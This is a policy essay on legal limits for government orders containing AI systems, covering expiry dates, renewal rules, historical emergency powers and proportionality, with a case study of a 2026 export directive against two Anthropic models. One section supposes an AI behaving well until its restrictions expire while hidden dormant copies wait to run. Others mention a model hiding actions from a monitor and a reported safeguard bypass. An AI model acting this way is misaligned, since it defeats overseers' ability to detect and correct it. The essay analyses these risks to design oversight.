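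Now suppose the developer removes the danger completely, but nobody lifts the order for another 60 days. The delay costs $3 billion, three-fifths of the loss that the order was meant to prevent. If orders expired after seven days, the waste would be at most $350 million, provided that whoever decides on renewal notices that the danger has gone. The waste could reach $1.5 billion with 30-day orders, and the full $3 billion with one of Ackerman's two-month extensions.

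Very short terms make it more likely that an order will lapse by mistake. If a shutdown costs $50 million a day and each day has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a $5 billion loss, a one-day lapse saves $50 million but adds $250 million in expected damage. The net loss of $200 million is four times the cost of one day of unnecessary shutdown.

The answer changes quickly as the feared loss grows. The table keeps the cost at $50 million a day.

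| Feared loss | Chance per day at which another day breaks even | Total chance over 60 days needed to justify $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | 60% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 6% |
| $500 billion | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| $5 trillion | 0.001% | 0.06% |

If renewal depended only on expected costs, a one in 100,000 chance per day of a $5 trillion loss would be enough to justify it. Nobody can measure so small a probability for a new kind of system, so an official could always claim that the true figure was higher. An expiry date would therefore hardly limit orders against the largest dangers unless the official also had to show some evidence about the system itself.

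### A system that waits for the date

Unlike a flood or an epidemic, an AI system might be able to plan around the date its restrictions end. A system that officials had only slowed down could behave well until then, and a dormant copy on another machine could be set to start running afterwards. This worry is theoretical for now, but it would be serious if systems became able to plan this way.

A system that isn't running can't plan anything, so the worry is about partly restricted systems and copies that investigators haven't found. An order against the developer's servers doesn't affect a hidden copy, so the order's expiry would matter in that case mainly because investigators might stop looking.

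Leaving out the end date wouldn't solve this, since officials will presumably lift the order one day and a system could wait for that too. A published date only makes it easier to time the wait. Keeping the date secret would be a poor remedy because the company, its customers and the courts need to know how long the order lasts.

When deciding whether to renew a containment order, officials would do better to give little weight to the system's good behaviour during containment. If they renewed an order only after a further incident, a system could end its containment by causing no incidents until the order expired. They should base the decision on what they find when they examine the system's weights and activity records and search for copies, and they should keep monitoring the system closely after the order ends.

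The weights and records that companies must preserve under H.R. 9917 would supply much of the necessary material. The bill treats concealment as a covered incident, so discovering that a contained system had been hiding something could also justify a new order. But if examiners caught the system hiding a capability during a controlled test, that might not count, because the bill excludes structured testing.

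### A lapse while the danger remains

An expiry date can also arrive before anyone has fixed the fault. Under the British Act, the regulations would lapse if either House failed to approve them in time. Under Ackerman's scheme, a minority of legislators could eventually force the release of a system that the majority considered dangerous.

When a shutdown order expires, it could give way to a lower response tier, such as throttling, with its own end date, rather than full release. This might also make the vote on renewal more meaningful. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that applies once the temporary one lapses. Few legislators would risk refusing to renew a shutdown if the system would then run unrestricted, but they could refuse more easily if it would still run under limits.

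Suppose throttling costs $5 million a day and removes 80 per cent of the danger, while a shutdown costs $50 million a day and removes all of it. If the feared loss is $5 billion, the shutdown is worth its extra $45 million only while the daily chance of the loss without restrictions is above 4.5 per cent. Below that, throttling is the better choice until the chance falls to 0.125 per cent. If officials could choose only between a shutdown and nothing, they would keep the shutdown until the chance fell to 1 per cent and then lift it. They would be too strict while the chance was between 4.5 and 1 per cent, and would leave no protection between 1 and 0.125 per cent, when throttling would still be worth its cost.

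Lower-tier restrictions also risk becoming normal. A company's system might stay throttled for years because nobody objected strongly enough to a mild restriction. Each tier therefore needs an expiry date, and no order must remain in force after the last tier expires.

A statute could also make renewal depend on technical findings. The agency might have to show that the fault is still present, that investigators have found working copies, or that their search is incomplete, and someone outside the agency could check the evidence. But no search can prove that every copy is gone, so an incomplete search could justify renewal for ever. The statute might therefore accept an incomplete search as a ground for only one or two renewals and then require positive evidence that the danger persists, which would apply Ackerman's rising threshold to evidence instead of votes.

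Such a rule would sometimes end an order while experts still couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Legislators who found that unacceptable could allow a further renewal if a large majority voted for it. The government would then at least need the opposition's agreement to extend the order without new evidence.

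## Whether expiry dates have held in past emergencies

Governments have usually renewed emergency powers when they were due to expire, or made them permanent before then. In a minority of cases the powers did expire on schedule, and the drafter of an AI containment law could copy some features of those cases. The evidence comes mostly from counter-terrorism, economic sanctions and the Covid-19 pandemic, since no government is known to have had to decide whether to renew the shutdown of an AI system.

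### Yearly renewal by the president alone

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, one of them from 1933. The Act lets a president declare a national emergency, which unlocks special powers in many other statutes, and it sets two limits on duration. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, according to the text published by the federal government's govinfo service. Every six months, each House of Congress also "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, according to the rule book of the House of Representatives.

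The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Sorting them shows that the anniversary rule has a poor record.

| Status of the emergency on 24 June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Renewed by the president within the past year | 44 |
| Still in its first year | 3 |
| Declared in 2024 or 2025, with no renewal or ending listed | 6 |
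| Ended by a president's order | 32 |
| Lapsed, or apparently lapsed, without renewal | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |

Between 47 and 53 emergencies were in force, and twelve of them were more than twenty years old. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a newsletter article from The Preamble, gives a similar figure. The anniversary rule ended at most five emergencies, and the president had already declared a replacement for one of them. Presidents ended 32 by order, but they folded several of those into new emergencies.

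The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The Congressional Research Service explained that it survived largely to provide a legal basis for settling questions of ownership (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it into a forty-eighth year because relations had not returned to normal and the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981.

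In January 2026 President Trump renewed an emergency over energy supply without further explanation, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026). Federal agencies had used the emergency to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking wind projects. Diamond, who works for an environmental law centre, takes this as proof that the shortage was a pretext. Either way, the Act did not require the president to show that a shortage still existed.

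The Act originally let both Houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overrule the executive this way. Lawfare's *The Supreme Court's Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* argues that the ruling wrecked the oversight scheme in the 1976 Act and in nearly 200 other statutes. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. *Back to Good* (Weitzman, 2021) points out that majorities in both Houses are therefore no longer enough to end an emergency.

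A dispute over Trump's border wall tested the amended rule in 2019. *Trust the Process* (Manne and Weinberger, 2020) records that the House voted 245 to 182 to end his emergency at the southern border and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, and neither House had the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The emergency ended only when President Biden revoked it on his first day in office in January 2021, five days after Trump had renewed it. Trump declared it again on his first day back in office in 2025.

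The six-monthly vote has worked no better. Early in 2019, the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had never met to hold one. According to a later analysis by the service on the FAS website, both Houses have treated the duty to vote as permission to consider a resolution if a member introduces one. Legislators have rarely used that option.

The Brennan Center's list also suggests that how long an emergency lasts depends on the kind of threat. The public can see when a disaster or epidemic has subsided, but a president cannot say when terrorism is over. An emergency declared after Hurricane Katrina lasted two months before President Bush ended it. The one for the 2009 influenza pandemic apparently lapsed after a year because nobody renewed it. The Covid-19 emergency lasted three years, until President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it. The emergency declared three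 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force.

### American surveillance powers that needed a vote

Congress gave itself a larger role in surveillance law by setting expiry dates. Sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, were due to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept an expiry date for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another and, under section 215, demands for business records. It also kept one for a 2004 power to monitor "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

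Congress kept extending those three provisions until 2015. By then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. The provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015, and a day later the USA FREEDOM Act restored them but ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on changes. Investigators could still use them in cases already open.

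The expiry date gave critics of bulk collection a chance to demand reform, but only after a leak revealed what the government was doing. When Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the public and many legislators knew nothing about the programme, so they could not use those renewals to correct the abuse.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date, which it extended in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Section 702 expired for the first time in June 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

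AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains how the renewal failed. Some legislators in both parties wanted to require the government to obtain a warrant before searching the collected material for information about Americans. Democrats who might otherwise have accepted a short extension refused because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. The House rejected the extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans voting against it. The immediate cause of the lapse was therefore a dispute over an appointment, though the demand for a warrant rule may have been an underlying cause.

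Collection under Section 702 continued after the statute lapsed. A special court approves the collection once a year, and each approval runs its full course even if the statute expires first, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Companies must keep handing over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The existing approvals last until 17 March 2027.

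An AI statute could easily reproduce this gap. If the authority to order shutdowns expired in June but existing orders ran for a year, a company might stay closed until the following spring under a power that no longer existed. The drafter would need to specify whether orders end when the authority does. A short grace period might be sensible, so that a dangerous system doesn't restart because of a dispute over an appointment, but nine months is hard to justify for that reason.

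Other powers also reduced the effect of the lapse. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of a warrant rule, notes that the government could still ask a court for permission to monitor a particular suspect. This made it easier for opponents of renewal to risk a lapse.

The dispute also shows how the executive can control the evidence for renewal. FBI director Kash Patel told a hearing that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, another opinion piece, says the special court had criticised the agencies in a ruling the government kept secret. Staff had reportedly used filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. If so, Patel's figure might leave out the searches that worried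 the court.

By late November 2026, supporters of section 702 were trying to avoid a separate vote on its renewal. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that they wanted to put the renewal into the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority could rewrite the programme. Legislators would then have to choose between funding the armed forces and insisting on a warrant rule. More than two dozen groups objected in a letter, which Common Dreams described in *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Requiring a separate vote on each renewal would help, though a later Congress could change that requirement.

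### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. It allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The powers lasted six months unless Parliament approved an order continuing them. Parliament repeatedly renewed them, and replaced the Act with similar ones in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent.

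Frequent votes did little to limit the powers here because members could accept or reject a continuation order but not amend it. To oppose one power, a member had to vote against all of them, possibly soon after an attack. Governments with a majority in the Commons could rely on winning. The votes did allow a minister to drop a power quietly, as happened in 1998 with the bans on entering Great Britain.

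Expiry dates worked more clearly in some later British laws. In 2006 Parliament let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charging them, but the limit would return to 14 days unless both Houses renewed the longer period, normally every year. In January 2011 a new coalition government let the 28-day limit lapse. The police could still hold suspects for 14 days, so ministers didn't have to remove a power the police regarded as essential. The coalition had also promised to review its predecessor's security laws, so the change of government probably mattered as much as the expiry date.

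The other success involved orders against individuals. In 2005 Parliament created control orders, which allowed ministers to impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects who had not been convicted. It renewed the power every year until 2011, then replaced it with a milder system of Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures. A notice imposing these measures lasted one year, and the minister could extend it once. To impose another, the minister needed evidence of terrorism-related activity since the first notice began.

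Several of the first notices ended in early 2014, when they reached their two-year limit. The minister could not restart them by repeating the original allegations, which is roughly the rule that the previous section suggested for AI containment. Critics worried about releasing people who were still dangerous but had behaved well under restriction, and Parliament raised the limit to five years in 2021. The strict evidence rule did end orders, but ending them created pressure to loosen the rule. The same could happen to a rule that forced officials to release an AI system they couldn't prove was still dangerous.

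The expiry date in the Coronavirus Act 2020 held better than the one in the 1974 Act. The Act's temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Members voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. The government ended some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers kept a few for longer, and Parliament made some provisions on remote court hearings permanent.

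The votes on the Coronavirus Act's powers look like a formality, and vaccines and falling death rates had a good deal to do with the powers ending. The Act's expiry clause also did not cover the most intrusive measures, the English lockdowns, which ministers imposed mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. That Act has no expiry date, so a vote to end the Coronavirus Act's powers would not have ended a lockdown. An expiry date in an AI containment law could leave the same gap if ministers can shut down the same data centre under an older statute.

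### France and the move into ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Under a 1955 law, an emergency declared by the government ends after twelve days unless parliament passes a statute to extend it. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. During the emergency, the police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Officials soon used these powers against climate activists before the Paris climate conference.

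The French parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande said that it would end later that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended it by another six months. A new AI incident close to an expiry date would create similar pressure to extend emergency powers, even if it involved a different system.

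The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but only because a law signed two days earlier had put versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, restrict suspects' movements, close places of worship and set up security zones around events. The new law was milder in some respects. For instance, a judge had to authorise searches, and officials could confine suspects to their municipality or a larger area, but not to their homes.

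These four powers had their own expiry date, 31 December 2020, but Parliament postponed it to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent. France normalised its emergency powers by putting them into permanent law, whereas the Iran emergency became normal through routine renewal. Counting only whether an emergency ended would make France look like a success, even though these powers continued.

Making an emergency power permanent isn't always wrong. A legislature may learn during an emergency that the police or a regulator already needed the power, and it can add safeguards when it makes the power permanent, as France did by involving judges. The objection is that the legislature decides after years in which officials have grown used to the power and the public has stopped noticing it. For AI, a permanent duty to ensure that systems can be shut down would be easier to defend than a permanent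 power for ministers to keep them switched off.

### What the comparative studies found

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, so if the chance of decline were 4 per cent in a normal year, it would be 7 per cent in an emergency year.

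The study can't show how much of the difference the emergency caused. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do it, and a war or an economic collapse may lead to both the declaration and the decline. Statistical controls help only with causes that researchers can measure. The study also compares emergencies with normal times, so it does not isolate the effect of an expiry date.

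In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions. They measured how much these provisions favour the executive and compared this with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for the disaster's severity. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages had more deaths, and the effect was larger where declaring an emergency was easier.

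The finding surprised the researchers, since strong powers should help a government respond quickly. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But countries with weak administrations may write stronger emergency clauses and handle floods badly, which would produce the same pattern. For AI containment, the finding is at least a reason to doubt that more executive power always means a better response, though it can't be used to decide how long an order should last.

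John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) reviewed the use of expiry dates in several countries after 2001 and found a mixed record. Canada is perhaps the clearest case of a legislature refusing renewal. In February 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending powers to arrest terrorism suspects preventively and to compel witnesses to testify. The governing party had only a minority of seats, and the authorities had hardly used the powers. Parliament brought them back in 2013, with another five-year limit.

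Expiry dates held less well in Australia. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, examines the clauses attached to some of the country's most controversial powers. In 2003 Parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency a three-year power to question and detain people who might have information about terrorism, and in 2006 it extended the power for ten years. It put a ten-year limit on control orders in 2005 and later extended that too. The paper argues that such clauses need a thorough independent review before each expiry date, because legislators otherwise have little basis for judging whether a power worked.

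These studies share a selection problem. Legislatures attach expiry dates mostly to powers that are already controversial, so a high renewal rate could mean that the clauses are weak or that the powers were useful. A low rate could mean that the clauses work or that the threat had faded and legislators would have repealed the powers anyway. The ideal test would compare the same power, against the same threat, with and without an expiry date, but no country has run one.

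Counting the emergencies in force at one moment also makes emergencies look longer than they usually are, because a count in June 2026 includes any that have lasted since 1979 but misses one that began and ended in 2005. About two in five of the 91 American declarations have ended. None of the figures include emergencies that officials never declared because they expected to have to defend them later.

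### Law or politics

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, would expect most expiry clauses to fail. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that politics restrains a modern president far more than law does. In their view, only the executive can act quickly and gather the relevant information in a crisis, so Congress delegates broad powers and judges defer. After the crisis, members of Congress have little reason to fight for their institution, and the president can veto any bill that takes the powers back. They count the National Emergencies Act among the statutes that failed to impose real limits.

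They still see political limits on presidents, who need public support, face elections and have to persuade people that a claimed emergency is genuine. Presidents may therefore accept limits voluntarily to show good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party or inviting an outside inquiry, because such limits would hinder a president with bad motives. On this view, adding an expiry date to an AI shutdown power achieves little unless ignoring the date or renewing the power would hurt the president politically.

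Richard Pildes replied in *Law and the President* (2012) that an act's legality affects its political consequences. Voters, officials and members of the president's own party respond differently to an act they think is unlawful, so a president who wants to be believed has a reason to obey the law. Aziz Huq similarly argued in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012) that law and politics can't be separated cleanly, since legal rules affect which opponents can organise and what they can block.

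The border emergency fits Posner and Vermeule's account well. Majorities in both Houses objected, but the law gave them no effective way to act, and an election settled the matter. Diamond also supports the account by noting that earlier presidents mostly reserved emergency powers other than economic sanctions for real crises, although the law hardly required it. That restraint did not come from the statute, and it proved easy to abandon.

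The lapse of Section 702 fits the replies better. Political anger about an appointment motivated the law's opponents, but they were able to make it lapse because it had an end date and they only had to block a renewal, as Gersen's account of temporary laws predicts. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down Trump's global tariffs also counts against the claim that judges always defer, though the court ruled on what the emergency statute allowed and not on whether an emergency existed.

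The disagreement matters for AI because the political restraints might be unusually weak at first. The public cannot see whether a model is still dangerous, and a minister could say the evidence is too sensitive to publish. A company with millions of users would complain loudly, which would help, but few politicians would want to take its side if it had just lost control of a system that killed people.

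### What the clauses that worked had in common

| Power | Term | Who renewed it | New evidence required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | One year | President | No | At least 47 in force in June 2026 |
| US section 215 and two related powers | Months to about four years | Congress | No | Lapsed in 2020 |
| US section 702 | Months to about six years | Congress | No | Lapsed in June 2026, with collection continuing |
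| UK temporary terrorism Acts | Six months, later one year | Parliament | No | Mostly permanent from 2000 |
| UK detention beyond 14 days | Usually one year | Parliament | No | Lapsed in 2011 |
| UK restrictions on a terrorism suspect | One year, extendable once | Minister | Yes, for a new notice | Several ended in 2014; limit raised in 2021 |
| French state of emergency | Twelve days, then months | Parliament | No | Ended in 2017; main powers became permanent |
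| Canadian preventive arrest and hearings | Five years | Parliament | No | Ended in 2007; restored in 2013 |

Short terms have not reliably ended emergency powers, and they do little when renewal is automatic. Britain's 1974 Act began with a six-month limit, but its powers became permanent, whereas Canada's powers ended after a five-year term. India caps each suspension of internet service at fifteen days, but officials can order another.

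Who votes seems to matter more. American presidents renewed emergencies alone and seldom let one lapse. British and French governments, which could normally count on a majority, won the renewals they wanted. Canada's refusal came under a minority government, and the American surveillance powers lapsed when the two Houses disagreed or members of the governing party defected. This supports Ackerman's idea of a rising majority, which would give opponents the same influence without depending on an election result. A vote can also matter before legislators hold it. Canada's government revoked the emergency it had declared under the Emergencies Act in 2022 while the Senate was still debating it.

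The evidence requirement has the fewest precedents. The only one in the table is Britain's rule on terrorism suspects, which ended several orders against people the government had considered dangerous. One example can't show how such a rule would work elsewhere, but this one is the closest match to an AI containment order because it applied to a named target and stopped a minister from relying indefinitely on old facts.

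A visible end to the threat helped expiry dates hold in the pandemics and after Hurricane Katrina. Having a milder power to fall back on also helped elsewhere, as with 14 days' detention in Britain and individual court orders for the American agencies. But the fallback can itself become permanent, as milder versions of France's emergency powers did.

A single AI incident can have a recognisable end, when the developer has found the fault, investigators have traced the copies and the attacks have stopped. The wider danger that AI systems might escape control has no such end, like the danger of terrorism. An order naming one system and one fault is therefore more likely to end than a general declaration of an AI emergency, which a government could renew for decades because another incident is always possible.

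Even a single incident may have no visible end, because dormant copies of the AI system could remain and no search can rule them out. An evidence requirement is therefore more important for AI than it was for Covid-19, and harder to satisfy honestly.

H.R. 9917 sets no end date for its orders, which makes it an even weaker limit on emergency powers than the National Emergencies Act, which requires the president to publish a notice every year to keep an emergency in force. Judging by the past 47 years, adding an annual notice to H.R. 9917 would barely improve it.

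An expiry date would also have to cover other emergency powers that officials could use instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI drew partly on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but renewed the emergency in March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. Its economic powers concern foreign threats and property, so they would be of limited use against a purely American company. A foreign-owned data centre or a model with foreign customers would be more exposed. Unless an AI statute applies its limits to every emergency power officials might use, the government could let a containment order expire and keep part of the restriction under the 2015 emergency.

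## Proportionality: the four-step test and the problem of extreme risks

A containment order with an expiry date can still be too harsh while it lasts, and proportionality limits that harshness. Courts in Britain, Canada, Germany and many other countries apply broadly similar versions of the test when a government measure restricts someone's rights. (A separate rule of the same name governs what states may do to one another.) American courts have no general proportionality test, so applying one to an American order can show how well the government justified the order but not how a US judge would rule.

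### The four steps

The best-known British version comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank asked the courts to cancel the order. Lord Reed, one of the nine judges, set out four questions:

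1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balance: do the effects on the people concerned outweigh the objective, counting only as much of it as the measure will achieve?

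A measure must pass all four steps. The suitability step is easy to pass, because the government need only show that the measure logically furthers its aim (UK Human Rights Blog, *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). Judges also don't insist on the mildest measure imaginable, because they leave the legislature some room to decide where to draw a line.

The wording of the balancing step matters a great deal for AI. If a shutdown lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, a judge should weigh the harm it causes against that one-percentage-point reduction in risk, not against the whole catastrophe.

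All nine judges accepted the test but split five to four on the result. The majority thought the Treasury had acted arbitrarily in singling out one bank, because the risk was inherent in banking and comparable banks posed it too. The minority, including Lord Reed himself, gave the Treasury a wide margin of judgement and would have upheld the order. So the outcome can depend less on the four questions than on how far judges trust the government's assessment.

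### How the test differs from cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses from each option to find the one with the largest net gain. Suppose that each day a shutdown would cost $50 million and prevent $60 million in expected losses, while throttling the system would cost $5 million and prevent $48 million. The net gain is $10 million a day from the shutdown and $43 million from throttling, so throttling is the better option by this measure.

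The shutdown might still pass the four steps. Its benefits exceed its costs, and the government could argue that throttling would compromise the objective because it gives less protection. The outcome would depend on whether a judge thought it unacceptable to give up $12 million of protection.

In other cases the four steps are stricter than a cost-benefit analysis. If a minister shut down one company's system to help a competitor, the order would fail at the first step because its aim is improper, but a cost-benefit analysis would count the competitor's profits as a gain. Restricting one Iranian bank may have done slightly more against nuclear proliferation than restricting none, but the majority still rejected the order because the Treasury couldn't explain why it had restricted only that bank.

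### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

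The government has explained little and has not published the directive. According to Just Security, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay quotes part of the letter, which requires a licence for both models. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names a section on emerging technologies in the 2018 Act as the basis, but this has not been confirmed.

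When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The remarks quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mention American leadership in AI but no specific danger.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. It says the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

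The company then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, though outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they follow a transparent process set by statute.

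On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credited this single classifier with ending the 18-day standoff, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

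### Which steps the directive passes

| Step | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Passes, if the aim was to prevent cyberattacks | Passes on the same condition |
| Suitability | Undecidable; fails if Anthropic's tests are right | Fails on the only reason known |
| Necessity | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Balance | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Preventing cyberattacks is clearly important enough to justify some restriction, but there is doubt about whether that was the government's real aim. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that relations had broken down earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute could have given the government a motive to retaliate, but it isn't evidence that it did. The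 government also lifted the controls after a technical fix, which fits a security aim better than retaliation.

On suitability, the R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This objection seems weak here, since people could reach Fable 5 only through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and Anthropic cut everyone off within hours. A better objection is that losing Fable 5 may not have hindered any attackers. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign attacker could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the government may have evidence that the bypass went further than Amazon's examples.

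The suspension of Mythos 5 is harder to defend. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards in the first place and only selected organisations could use it. Officials may have worried about foreign staff at those organisations, but they haven't said so.

The government's best argument on necessity is that it had to act quickly. On the evening of 12 June it could not be sure how far the bypass went, and the new classifier took about two weeks to arrive. That would justify a short suspension while experts investigated. But Fable 5 already diverted many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to divert every code-review request too and leave the rest of the service running. They could also have restricted access by organisation from the start, as they did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. They chose a nationality rule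 that the company could not apply, which turned a partial restriction into a total one.

On the balancing step, Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and knew of no bypass that had led to harm. The burden of the measure was therefore large, and its benefit depends on evidence that the government has not disclosed.

The Bank Mellat ruling is also relevant to how officials gave the order to Anthropic. The judges held by six to three that fairness required the Treasury to hear the bank before making its order, because a warning would not have defeated the order's purpose. If officials had spoken to Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June, they would have learned that it couldn't sort users by nationality. Warning a developer during a loss of control could be riskier, since the system might be able to read the developer's messages.

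### What "proportionate" means in H.R. 9917

H.R. 9917, a US House of Representatives bill, would probably not have applied to the June episode, because a user getting past a filter isn't clearly one of the four kinds of incident it covers. It would also have provided a weaker test, because it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to fit an order to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident but doesn't mention the order's own effects.

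Suppose a model used in 300 hospitals hides an action from a monitoring tool at one of them. The Secretary could suspend that hospital's account or shut the model down everywhere. The incident's nature and immediacy are the same in either case, so the bill gives no reason to prefer the suspension, which would leave the other 299 hospitals unaffected. It doesn't require the Secretary to consider whether the shutdown would work or whether the suspension would be enough.

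Only the bill's passage on rulemaking mentions disruption of critical infrastructure. It describes measures suited to the "severity and immediacy" of a risk, while the clause on orders uses "nature" instead of "severity". A court might decide that the nature of an incident includes its severity, but a company would have to bring a case to find out.

A judge could also read more into the word "proportionate". Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The appeals court in Washington could therefore adopt something like the four steps, though it would have little American precedent to draw on.

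Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the Secretary to find, in writing, that the action is likely to reduce the danger, that no other action available at the time would reduce it about as much with less disruption, and that the expected harm to users and third parties does not exceed the harm prevented. In a fast-moving incident, the Secretary could issue a one-paragraph finding and follow it with a fuller version a day or two later.

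### When the feared loss is human extinction

The last part of that sentence works for ordinary dangers, but not if officials fear that an AI system could kill everyone. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a round figure close to those American agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. The table shows how small a reduction in the chance of extinction would then justify various measures. The daily costs are rough assumptions and leave out any deaths the measures cause.

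| Measure | Cost per day | Cut in the daily chance of extinction that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down one company's model | $50 million | 1 in 1.6 billion |
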